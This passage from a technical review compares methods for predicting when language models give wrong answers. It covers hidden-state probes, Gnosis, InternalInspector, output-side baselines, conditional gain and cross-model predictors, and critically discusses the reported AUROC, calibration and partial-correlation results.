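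Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with seven trained detectors on ten datasets, using Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much of the possible improvement in answer quality each score achieves when a system rejects up to half of its answers. A random score gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. RAUQ averaged 0.43. With training data from the same dataset, the best trained detector averaged 0.54. When the detectors were trained only on the other nine datasets, none averaged more than 0.28. The average log-probability per token, which needs no training, averaged 0.39.

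The comparison did not include uncertainty heads, which held up much better in their own tests. But those tests changed only the subject being described, whereas a detector in the comparison might be trained on questions and summaries and then tested on translation. The advantage of a trained detector therefore depends on how closely its training data matches the intended use.

### All layers at one token

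*InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses every layer of LLaMA-2-7B instead of choosing one. At the last token, it records each layer's hidden state, attention output and feed-forward output. These form a 32 × 4,096 × 3 block, which a convolutional network can process like an image with three colour channels. A classifier then estimates whether the answer is correct.

Training adds a contrastive loss to the usual cross-entropy. The contrastive loss pushes the network to give similar internal representations to answers that are both right or both wrong, and different representations to a right answer and a wrong one.

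Across six datasets of factual, common-sense and reading questions, InternalInspector judged 75% to 82% of answers correctly, compared with 58% to 62% for SAPLMA. Without the contrastive loss, its accuracy was 60% to 66%. Most of the gain therefore came from the training objective, and using all the layers added at most about four points over SAPLMA. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on task types other than the one tested, accuracy fell to between 54% and 62%.

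### All tokens at once

Gnosis, which Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, introduced, uses the last layer's hidden states for every token and attention maps from across the network. A long answer makes these inputs very large. For 12,000 tokens, a single attention map is a table with 144 million cells. Gnosis therefore reduces everything to a fixed size first:

1. Pool the hidden states into 192 vectors and shrink each attention map to a 256 × 256 grid. In a sequence of 12,000 tokens, each vector then summarises about 62 tokens.
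2. Pass the 192 vectors through convolutions, which detect patterns among neighbouring positions, and then through attention layers that combine distant positions. The result is one vector that describes the hidden states.
3. Summarise each attention map with a small convolutional network and fixed statistics, such as how spread out the weights are and how much falls on nearby tokens. Arrange the summaries by layer and attention head, combine them, and reduce them to a second vector.
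4. Join the two vectors and pass them through a small gated network, which can vary the weight of each feature from answer to answer. A sigmoid turns its output into the probability that the answer is correct.

Gnosis has about 5 million parameters. Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate copy for each frozen model. The training data contained two solutions to each of about 14,000 maths problems and one answer to each of 40,000 TriviaQA questions. They tested it on competition maths, new TriviaQA questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that was not in the training data. The table gives AUROC for answers by Qwen3-1.7B. The Skywork model is a reward model, a language model trained to rate answers.

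| Predictor | Maths | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Small probe on one token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis, hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gnosis, attention maps only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Gnosis, both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

On TriviaQA, hidden states alone account for the whole gain over the probe. This seems to conflict with the results for the uncertainty heads, which hidden states made worse. The difference may come from the training data, since Gnosis was trained on tens of thousands of varied questions and the uncertainty heads only on biographies. On maths, combining both inputs improved the score by 0.03, but the test has fewer than 200 distinct problems, so a difference that small could be chance.

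Averaging all the hidden states and passing the result to a small network gave an AUROC of only 0.82 on maths, less than the one-token probe. Including every token is therefore not enough, and the order and position of the signals seem to matter. The one-token probe may also be a weak baseline, since it did worse than plain entropy on MMLU-Pro. Orgad and colleagues reached 0.85 on TriviaQA with a linear probe on a well-chosen token and layer, though for a different model, Mistral-7B.

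Gnosis took about 25 milliseconds to score an answer, whatever its length. The Skywork reward model took 930 milliseconds with answers of up to 12,000 tokens and 2,465 milliseconds with answers of up to 24,000. Gnosis gets its inputs from computation that the answering model has already done, while the reward model has to process the whole answer again. But Gnosis requires storing the attention maps, which fast attention software normally avoids.

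### Where Gnosis did less well

Gnosis sometimes did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model that wrote a short analysis of each answer before scoring it. On Qwen3-1.7B's answers to TriviaQA, Gemini had an AUROC of 0.90 and Gnosis 0.87. Gemini can probably answer many trivia questions that a 1.7-billion-parameter model can't. On answers from the larger gpt-oss-20b, Gemini led by 0.78 to 0.75 on MMLU-Pro and by 0.92 to 0.85 on maths.

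The maths figure for Gemini may be unreliable. About 45% of gpt-oss-20b's answers in that test were wrong. At that error rate, Gemini's reported Brier score and its reported ECE of 0.10 cannot both be right, because the Brier score is about twice as bad as always predicting the average accuracy. In the same set of results, one baseline has the same five figures for two different models, which suggests a copying error.

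Gnosis's advantage over simple scores was also smaller for gpt-oss-20b. On TriviaQA, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.83 and entropy had 0.79, a gap of 0.04. The gap for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.23.

Ghasemabadi and Niu left out responses without a valid final answer. This matters most for Qwen3-8B, which failed to give one on 36% of the maths problems, so Gnosis's AUROC of 0.97 for that model covers only the other 64%.

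A copy trained on Qwen3-1.7B could also score answers by larger models in the same family. On maths answers from the 4-billion-parameter "thinking" model, it had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.96 for a copy trained on that model. Transfer worked less well between models that write in different styles. The larger models' hidden states have a different size, so the small model presumably processes their answers and supplies its own hidden states to the predictor. In that case, the scores depend on how the small model represents the answers, and the result doesn't show that both models contain the same error signal.

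Gnosis was trained only on complete answers, but it also worked on unfinished ones. Given the first 40% of a maths solution, it did as well as the probe and the Skywork model did on full solutions. In live use, however, no one can tell when an answer is 40% complete.

Ghasemabadi and Niu did not compare Gnosis with several strong competitors: P(True), sample agreement, semantic entropy, a LoRA predictor and an uncertainty head. Sample agreement would be an especially useful baseline for competition maths, where final answers are short and easy to compare. A LoRA predictor trained on the same answers would show whether Gnosis's elaborate design does better than fine-tuning the model to grade them.

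## Do hidden states predict errors better than outputs do?

Probes and confidence heads often beat softmax confidence, but a predictor based on outputs can also use the other token probabilities, the wording of the answer and agreement among samples. Whether a predictor using only hidden states ranks answers better than one using only outputs is a separate question from how much hidden states improve a predictor that already uses the outputs well. The second question matters more to someone running an open-weight model, who has the outputs anyway.

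Hidden states contain at least as much information as the next-token probabilities, because the model computes those probabilities from its last hidden state. A probe trained on hidden states can still predict errors less accurately, because it has to learn which of several thousand numbers matter from a limited number of labelled answers. The hidden states from one answer also don't show what the model would write if sampled again.

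Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, call the improvement from adding hidden states the conditional gain:

conditional gain = AUROC(outputs + hidden states) − AUROC(outputs)

How much a probe adds to an output-side score depends on how much their mistakes overlap, as well as on how well each performs alone. Suppose each has an AUROC of 0.80. If they rank the answers identically, combining them still gives 0.80. If both scores are normally distributed and their mistakes are unrelated, the best combination reaches 0.88.

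### A large advantage on maths problems

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found one of the largest advantages for hidden states. They had Qwen2.5-3B solve MATH-500 problems step by step, and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of each solution, using only 100 problems for training. The probe's AUROC was 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five samples, 0.721 for P(True), 0.676 for sequence log-probability and 0.674 for stated confidence. On a 1-to-5 scale, the model rated its correct solutions 4.87 on average and its wrong ones 4.55.

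A probe on the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, while a classifier that used word counts from the same step reached 0.590. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to a sign of error in the hidden state that does not appear in the text. But the hidden state at that step also depends on the problem, which was not part of the word-count classifier's input, so the probe may partly have detected hard problems. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) also warns that problem difficulty, solution length and the form of the answer all predict correctness. The first-step result is imprecise because it comes from only 89 solutions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.634 to 0.840. On those solutions, even the full-solution probe reached only 0.800.

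To control for difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so it detected more than difficulty. For Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.45. Each comparison includes only the problems that had both right and wrong solutions, of which there were at most 24.

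The probe was much weaker on some other models. On 200 held-out problems, its AUROC was 0.724 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B. Cross-validation on the 100 training problems had given 0.918 for the 1.5B model, so the paper's best figure, 0.977 for Qwen2.5-72B, may also be too high, since it comes only from cross-validation. The comparison with output-side signals covers only Qwen2.5-3B, the model on which the probe did best on held-out problems. If sample agreement works about as well on the 1.5B and 7B models as on the 3B model, it would beat the probe on both.

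Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the model's reasoning. None of their four methods worked reliably:

- **Steering:** They subtracted the probe's error direction from the hidden states during generation. Accuracy rose by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting lowered it by 6 points for the 3B model.
- **Selection:** They let the probe choose among 12 solutions. The 3B model's accuracy was 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote.
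- **Revision:** They asked the model to correct its solutions. Revising every solution cost 3 points, and letting the probe choose between the original and the revision changed nothing.
- **Patching:** They mixed hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt. An equal mix lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

A signal can predict errors without causing them, so the failure of steering and patching doesn't count against the probe as a predictor. The selection result does count against it, because selection only requires ranking solutions to the same problem, and counting the final answers did this better. Orgad and colleagues' probe on Mistral-7B was more successful at choosing among sampled answers.

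### Closer results on trivia and forecasting

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states with stated confidence on six instruction-tuned models. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers to get token probabilities at every layer. From these probabilities they computed entropy and similar features. They trained a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, on each kind of input. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA, then on MMLU.

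| Model | Stated confidence | Hidden state, best layer | Logit-lens features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.783 / 0.590 | 0.647 / 0.740 | 0.790 / 0.798 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.512 / 0.501 | 0.631 / 0.684 | 0.847 / 0.771 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.537 / 0.560 | 0.647 / 0.576 | 0.835 / 0.767 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.592 / 0.557 | 0.616 / 0.736 | 0.747 / 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.736 / 0.562 | 0.774 / 0.728 | 0.826 / 0.939 |
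| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.687 / 0.629 | 0.735 / 0.733 | 0.812 / 0.711 |

Hidden states predicted errors better than stated confidence did in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, where asking the model how sure it was of its answer worked much better than the hidden-state classifier. Gemma 2 9B's stated confidence on TriviaQA was also better (0.742) when the model gave it without first writing an answer.

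The hidden-state scores could probably have been higher. Liu and colleagues used only the first token of the answer, and a random forest is a poor fit for thousands of numbers that each carry a little information. Orgad and colleagues had reached 0.83 on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B using a linear probe on the exact answer token.

The logit-lens features combine internal and output-side information, since the last layer's probabilities are the model's actual output. On TriviaQA, the most important features were the last layer's entropy and cross-entropy, but for every model, a classifier using only the earlier layers did better than one using only the last layer. This comparison doesn't measure how much the earlier layers would add to a predictor that already uses sampling or the answer's text.

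For one specialised forecasting model, a probe on hidden states was no better than the model's stated confidence at separating correct forecasts from wrong ones. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict world events from news articles. Over 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.756 and stated confidence had 0.758. The model was right on about 90% of questions when an article in the prompt mentioned the answer and on about 30% otherwise, so both scores may largely reflect whether the prompt contained the answer.

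The probe was better calibrated than the stated confidence, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093. But the probe was trained on correctness labels, while the stated confidence was not recalibrated. In a separate maths experiment, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a Qwen3-8B model trained to state its confidence accurately. The recalibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. Recalibrating the stated confidence on the same labels might therefore remove much of the probe's calibration advantage in forecasting.

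On two general-purpose models, the probe ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did, by 0.768 to 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and by 0.783 to 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. Some of the reasoning the probe used already contained an answer or a probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the probe's advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air but fell to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where it could have been due to chance.

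The maths experiment also shows that a better output signal narrows the gap. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the AUROC on competition problems was 0.894 for the probe and 0.752 for token log-probability. For the version trained to state its confidence accurately, the figures were 0.929 and 0.865. The probe's advantage more than halved, even though the probe also improved.

### Adding hidden states to a full set of output signals

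None of these comparisons measures conditional gain, but Li and colleagues measured it for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In identifier recall, the model sees a description of an attack technique or software weakness and must give its catalogue number. An answer counts as wrong only if it contains a number that doesn't exist, so a real number for the wrong technique counts as right. The other task is ordinary multiple choice.

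They grouped the output-side information, which here includes the prompt, into five blocks:

| Block | Identifier recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | The identifiers in the answer | The chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and word overlap |
| Text | The full answer | The text of the chosen option |
| Generation and sampling | Token probabilities, sample agreement, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, sample agreement |
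| Prompt | The prompt and task type | The question and all options |

They combined the blocks by stacking, which trains one model on the scores of several others:

1. Train a logistic regression on each block, so that every answer gets five scores.
2. Train a second logistic regression to combine the five scores. This is the output-side baseline.
3. Train a probe on the hidden states and give its score to the second regression as a sixth input.
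4. Compare the AUROC of the two combinations on questions outside the training data.

The second regression might give a block too much weight if that block had memorised its training answers. During training, each answer's scores therefore come from models that were not trained on that answer.

| Model and task | Outputs | Hidden states | Both | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
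| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama, multiple choice, with full response text | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Llama usually wrote an explanation with its answer, while Qwen usually wrote just a letter, so the last row is the fairer test for Llama. Including the explanation in the baseline cut the gain by a third, and the 95% confidence interval for the remaining gain is 0.026 to 0.052.

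Hidden states had their highest standalone scores on recall but added the least there, because the outputs already ranked nearly all the answers correctly. An AUROC of 0.989 means that 1.1% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer are misordered, so even a perfect predictor could gain only 0.011. The two tasks look much more alike when the gain is measured as a share of the pairs the outputs misordered. Hidden states corrected about 14% of those pairs on recall for both models, compared with 16% for Qwen and 17% for Llama on multiple choice, using the full-response baseline for Llama.

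The recall baseline is this strong partly because the same made-up identifiers recur. A predictor given only Qwen's identifiers had an AUROC of 0.983, which it could reach by memorising which ones are fake. In a variant of the task, Li and colleagues split the identifiers into five blocks and tested on each in turn. The baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029. The variant also changed the labels and hidden states, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the tiny gain on recall is partly due to the dataset.

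A weak baseline makes the gain from hidden states look larger. Without the generation and sampling signals, the multiple-choice gain rose to 0.257 for Qwen and 0.222 for Llama, even though the combined predictors got worse. For Qwen, these signals are six numbers per answer, but on their own they had an AUROC of 0.826, almost the same as the 0.829 from a hidden state of 3,584 numbers. Comparing the probe only with the answer's text would have made hidden states seem essential.

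The size of the gain also depends on how well the probe and the baseline use their information. Li and colleagues fixed the probe's layer in advance, and another layer might have worked better. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network reduced Qwen's multiple-choice gain to 0.005, which could be chance. The baseline did not include semantic entropy, and adding it might have reduced the gain further.

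### Removing the effect of confidence

Partial correlation answers a similar question without training a combined predictor. It measures how closely two quantities move together after removing what a third quantity explains. For a probe score x, an error measure y and confidence z, with r for the ordinary correlations, it is

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Suppose the probe score and the error measure have a correlation of .50, and each has a correlation of −.70 with confidence. The partial correlation, controlling for confidence, is (.50 − .49) / .51 = .02, so the probe score adds almost nothing to confidence as a predictor of error. If the correlations with confidence were −.50 instead, the partial correlation would be .33.

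*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applied this measure to 14 models from six families as they processed Wikipedia text. It measured error as the loss on each token, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual next token. The analysis used ranks instead of raw values and controlled for softmax confidence and the activation norm (the length of the hidden-state vector).

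These controls removed an average of 60% of the probe's correlation with loss (range 44% to 76%). For GPT-2, the correlation fell from .514 to .289. Softmax confidence accounted for all of that drop, and the activation norm added nothing.

Some of the remainder still comes from the output, because also controlling for entropy lowered GPT-2's figure to .211 and Qwen2.5-7B's from .240 to .103. In a separate test on GPT-2, Carmichael added a small network that predicted loss from the last layer's hidden states, and .140 remained. Earlier layers therefore contained some information that this network could not recover from the last layer.

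### Why the signal survives in some models and not others

The partial correlation was between .21 and .28 for Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. It was .286 for Llama 3.2 1B but only about .09 for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Carmichael considers values up to .15 too weak to distinguish from a failed probe.

Different companies train their models differently, so Carmichael turned to Pythia, a family of models that share their training data and most of their training procedure. Six sizes had partial correlations between .21 and .38. The 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models had about .11, and a second 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on data without duplicates, had .10. The three models with the weakest correlations all have 24 layers and 16 attention heads per layer, unlike any of the others. Size can't explain the result, because the 1-billion-parameter model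 is between them in size and had a correlation of .246.

Saved copies from different points in training show that the 1.4B model lost a signal it once had:

| Training step | Pythia 1B (16 layers, 8 heads) | Pythia 1.4B (24 layers, 16 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | .315 | .297 |
| 1,000 | .303 | .314 |
| 16,000 | .134 | .123 |
| 32,000 | .252 | .113 |
| 64,000 | .257 | .214 |
| 128,000 | .206 | .125 |
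| 143,000 (end) | .246 | .106 |

The 1.4B model ended up predicting text better than the 1B model, so a model can improve at its main task while its errors become harder to detect from its hidden states.

Carmichael concludes that architecture determines whether training preserves the signal, but the evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The number of layers and the number of heads changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Each design was trained only once, apart from the pair trained on different versions of the data, and the values fluctuate during training. At step 64,000, for example, the 1.4B model was back in the range of the stronger models. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers, heads and hidden-state dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B, but its partial correlation was .313, so the training procedure must matter too.

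Per-token loss is also a poor measure of whether an answer is wrong, because a surprising but true word has a high loss and a common falsehood can have a low one. Loss is closely tied to the output by definition, too. If a model's probabilities were perfectly calibrated given its hidden state, the expected loss on the next token would equal the entropy of the output, and a probe couldn't predict loss any better than that entropy does. The 60% figure therefore can't be carried over to probes trained on correctness labels.

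In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested correctness probes on an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, whose base version had almost no signal by Carmichael's measure. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, the probes were 21 to 25 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor based on the question's text. That margin was two to six times the one for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei's baseline left out token probabilities, so part of the margin may reflect ordinary confidence, but a model can evidently fail the per-token test and still have hidden states that predict wrong answers.

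### One in eight errors

Carmichael also tested the Wikipedia-trained probes on questions from SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension), MedQA (medical exams) and TruthfulQA, with instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. The probe and softmax confidence each flagged 20% of the answers. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task, 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors were flagged only by the probe. Carmichael summarises this as catching about one in eight errors that confidence misses, although the percentages are shares of all errors, including those that confidence caught.

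The probe catches errors that confidence misses, but a random alarm could catch as many. If flagging the 20% of answers with the lowest confidence catches 40% of the errors, flagging 20% at random would catch a fifth of the remaining errors, or 12% of the total. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, Carmichael calculated that errors flagged by a random alarm but not by confidence would make up 13.0% of all errors, compared with 14.9% for the probe. There is no such calculation for the question-answering tasks, so those results don't show that the probe is useful there. On fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57.

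### Why the comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Yuan and colleagues' probe beat stated confidence by 0.28 and sample agreement by 0.13 on the same model and task. The classifier also matters. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) used RAGTruth, a set of summaries and answers based on source documents, in which annotators marked the unsupported passages. A published logistic regression on attention weights from a separate model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.73. A recurrent network, which can follow a false passage from word to word, reached 0.838 on the same attention weights. The same kind of network reached 0.840 without any of the writing model's internals, using the text, its agreement with the source, and word probabilities from a small outside model.

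The task also helps explain the RAGTruth result. When the source document is available, comparing the answer with it exposes many errors that would otherwise require examining the model's internals. Maths problems don't come with such a document, but a model can often work out enough of the problem for its hidden states to show a mismatch, as in the addition experiments by Sun and colleagues. Hidden states don't have this advantage on every reasoning task. When Yuan and colleagues trained and tested their probes on ARC-Challenge, held-out AUROC was only 0.54 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.69 for Qwen2.5-7B.

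Outputs are least informative when the model gives a falsehood a high probability, so the type of error matters. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that token log-probabilities barely separated true from false responses on TruthfulQA (0.54) or RAGTruth (0.51). On the hallucination benchmark HaluBench, SAPLMA averaged 0.878 across twelve models. Five other methods based on internal states, including semantic entropy probes, stayed near chance on every dataset. Using hidden states therefore doesn't guarantee a better predictor, even where token probabilities fail.

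Hidden states may also add more for choosing between answers than for spotting hard questions. Kirin found that hidden states from early in a maths solution added little to predicting errors across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong solutions to the same question.

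## Can a model predict its own errors better than another model can?

Users of a closed model can't train a probe on its hidden states, because the provider doesn't release them. This would hardly matter if a second model could predict the first one's errors as well as a probe could, and one such predictor might even work for many models. But if the hidden states contain information about the model's errors that no other model can supply, users of closed models have to predict errors without it.

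An early result favoured outside models. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) found that token probabilities from weaker open models gave better confidence estimates for GPT-4's answers than GPT-4's stated confidence did. GPT-4's own token probabilities were not available, so the outside models were compared only with its stated confidence, which is a weak signal.

### Two large models predicting each other

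In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) made a more even comparison. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answered MMLU questions, and a judging model with access to the reference answers labelled each response correct or incorrect. They then fine-tuned both models with low-rank adapters to predict their own correctness and each other's. Some predictors saw only the question, while others also saw the answer. They trained each predictor on about 10,000 questions and tested it on about 3,500. The table gives AUROC.

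| Answers by | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted errors better than Llama in all four comparisons, even when the answers were Llama's. It also scores higher on MMLU (83.5% against Llama's 78.3%), so it can detect more wrong answers.

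Averaging over the two models cancels out this difference in general ability. With only the question visible, a model's AUROC for predicting its own errors was 0.013 higher than the other model's AUROC for predicting those errors, which could easily be chance. With the answer visible, it was 0.017 lower, possibly because a model tends to accept its own misconceptions, as with P(True).

Fine-tuning might have erased some of the models' ability to predict their own errors, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training them. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of errors for all five models, and its AUROC was lowest (0.794) when it predicted its own. Gemma3-4B also did worst on itself, while Mistral-7B did best on itself.

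### Learning from several models' past answers

One predictor can learn from many models if it matters little whose answers it judges. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on labelled answers from eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each training example contains a question, the name of the model that answered, its answer, and a request to say whether the answer is correct. As with P(True), the score is the probability of "yes". The same test questions are held out for all eight models, so the predictor never trains on any model's answer to a test question.

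This shared predictor had an average AUROC of 0.866 on MMLU, compared with 0.825 for eight predictors that each trained on one model's answers. A shared predictor trained on TriviaQA reached 0.901 on that dataset, compared with 0.869 for the separate ones. The MMLU predictor also worked for models outside its training data. It reached 0.876 on Phi-3-mini's answers, while a predictor trained on those answers reached 0.853. On Qwen3-32B's answers, it did as well as a predictor trained on them.

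Testing the shared predictor on a new dataset mainly hurt its calibration. On Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, the shared predictor trained on MMLU had almost the same AUROC as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but a higher ECE (0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data lowered its ECE to 0.031.

Part of the shared predictor's lead came from more training, because it saw eight times as many answers as each separate predictor. When Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds until validation loss began to rise, the separate predictor for Llama3.1-8B improved from 0.857 to 0.894 and the shared predictor improved from 0.890 to 0.912. The shared predictor's lead shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

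The shared predictor seems to learn little about each model's particular strengths. For Llama3.1-8B on MMLU, its AUROC was 0.781 when given only the question, 0.852 when also given the chosen option, and 0.890 when given the full response. Removing the model's name from the input that included the chosen option lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of the predictor's success therefore probably comes from recognising questions that are hard for many models and from checking the answers.

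### How much the question gives away

The same explanation could apply to a probe that seems to detect a model's internal uncertainty. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well the question alone predicts errors. They encoded the questions with a 22.7-million-parameter sentence encoder, which is too small to store many of the answers. A classifier trained on the resulting vectors predicted whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly, with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

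The highest score was 0.888, from a probe on Llama's own hidden states, tested on ParaRel, a set of factual questions in 31 subject areas. Some areas were much easier for Llama than others, and some of the labels were faulty. For example, the only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field of work was "physics", although he was also a mathematician. A classifier can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong without learning anything about Llama's knowledge.

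When Seo and colleagues tested on subject areas that were absent from training, the encoder's AUROC fell from 0.826 to 0.576 and the probe's fell to 0.703. They also removed the questions that offer a choice between two answers from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. The probe's AUROC then fell from 0.806 to 0.732, and the encoder reached only 0.554.

They attribute the gap between probe and encoder to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. But an 8-billion-parameter model may also represent the question better than a small encoder does, so some of the gap could come from features of the question.

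Seo and colleagues also tried a signal from the model's output that depends less on the topic. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. On the new ParaRel areas, this score had an AUROC of 0.731, higher than the probe's 0.703.

### How agreement can hide private information

Another language model of similar size is a stronger baseline than a small encoder. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. The probes' inputs were hidden states from the end of the question, taken from either the target or another model. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and the questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two maths datasets (MATH and GSM1K).

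On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave little or no advantage in predicting its errors. The figures here are averaged over layers, and the outside models include the larger Qwen3-32B. On factual questions, Gemma's own states beat those of the best outside model by about 0.02 AUROC. For Llama and Qwen2.5, the difference was between −0.012 and +0.002. Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so its small lead may just mean that it represents questions well. No model had an advantage on maths.

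Two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. This agreement can hide information about a model's correctness that is present only in its own hidden states. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and are both right or both wrong on 80 of them. A's hidden states predict whether A is right with 80% accuracy. B's hidden states predict B's correctness perfectly but contain nothing specific to A. Because of the agreement, B's hidden states also predict A's correctness with 80% accuracy, so A's would show no advantage even if they contained information that B's lack.

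| Outcome | Questions | Correct predictions from A's states | Correct predictions from B's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| Only A right | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Only B right | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Predictions of A's errors are equally accurate over all 100 questions whether they use A's states or B's, even though only A's states contain private information about A. On the 20 questions where the models differ, A's states give 16 correct predictions and B's give none.

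Combining the two signals would raise AUROC from 0.80 to 0.90, a conditional gain that a contest between them doesn't measure.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained their probes on all the questions but tested them only on those that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. Training only on those questions would have ruined the test, because a probe on B's states could get a perfect score by reversing B's signal.

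### A small advantage on facts and none on maths

On these disagreements, probes on each model's own states beat the best outside probes on all three factual datasets, by 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers. Seven of the nine differences were statistically significant with Qwen3-32B included, and all nine were significant with it excluded. Ashuach and colleagues summarise the advantage as about 5%, which is a share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, not five points of AUROC.

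Both kinds of probe were weak on these questions. The published differences and percentages imply that the models' own probes had average AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.57. Their advantage was larger at the best layers, between 0.03 and 0.08. It was absent in early layers and appeared roughly a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network.

A model's own probes had no consistent advantage on maths. On GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems, the outside probes often did better, but each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that answering a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure, which any model can detect. These probes used only the question, so they could not test for private signals that might arise while a model works out a solution.

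The disagreement test partly answers Seo and colleagues' objection. Both models process the same question, so both probes can use its topic and format. One model might represent those features better, but that can't explain why each model's own probe predicts its errors better than the other model's probe does. At least some of the factual signal must therefore be specific to the model.

The test is less useful for measuring the size of that signal. Choosing disagreements makes B's signal misleading, not just unhelpful. In the example, random guessing would get 10 of the 20 predictions right, while a probe on B's states gets none. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from this handicap on the outside probe.

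The objection still applies to the full test sets. In another experiment, Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns before giving it to the target model. Probes kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka and about 75% on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Some of that remaining performance could still come from private information, since a model's hidden states may reflect how familiar a name is to that model.

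During deployment, users can't tell which questions belong to the disagreement set, because selecting them requires knowing whether each model answered correctly. Users can still check whether two models' answers match. Adding a second model's hidden states may also help catch self-consistent errors.

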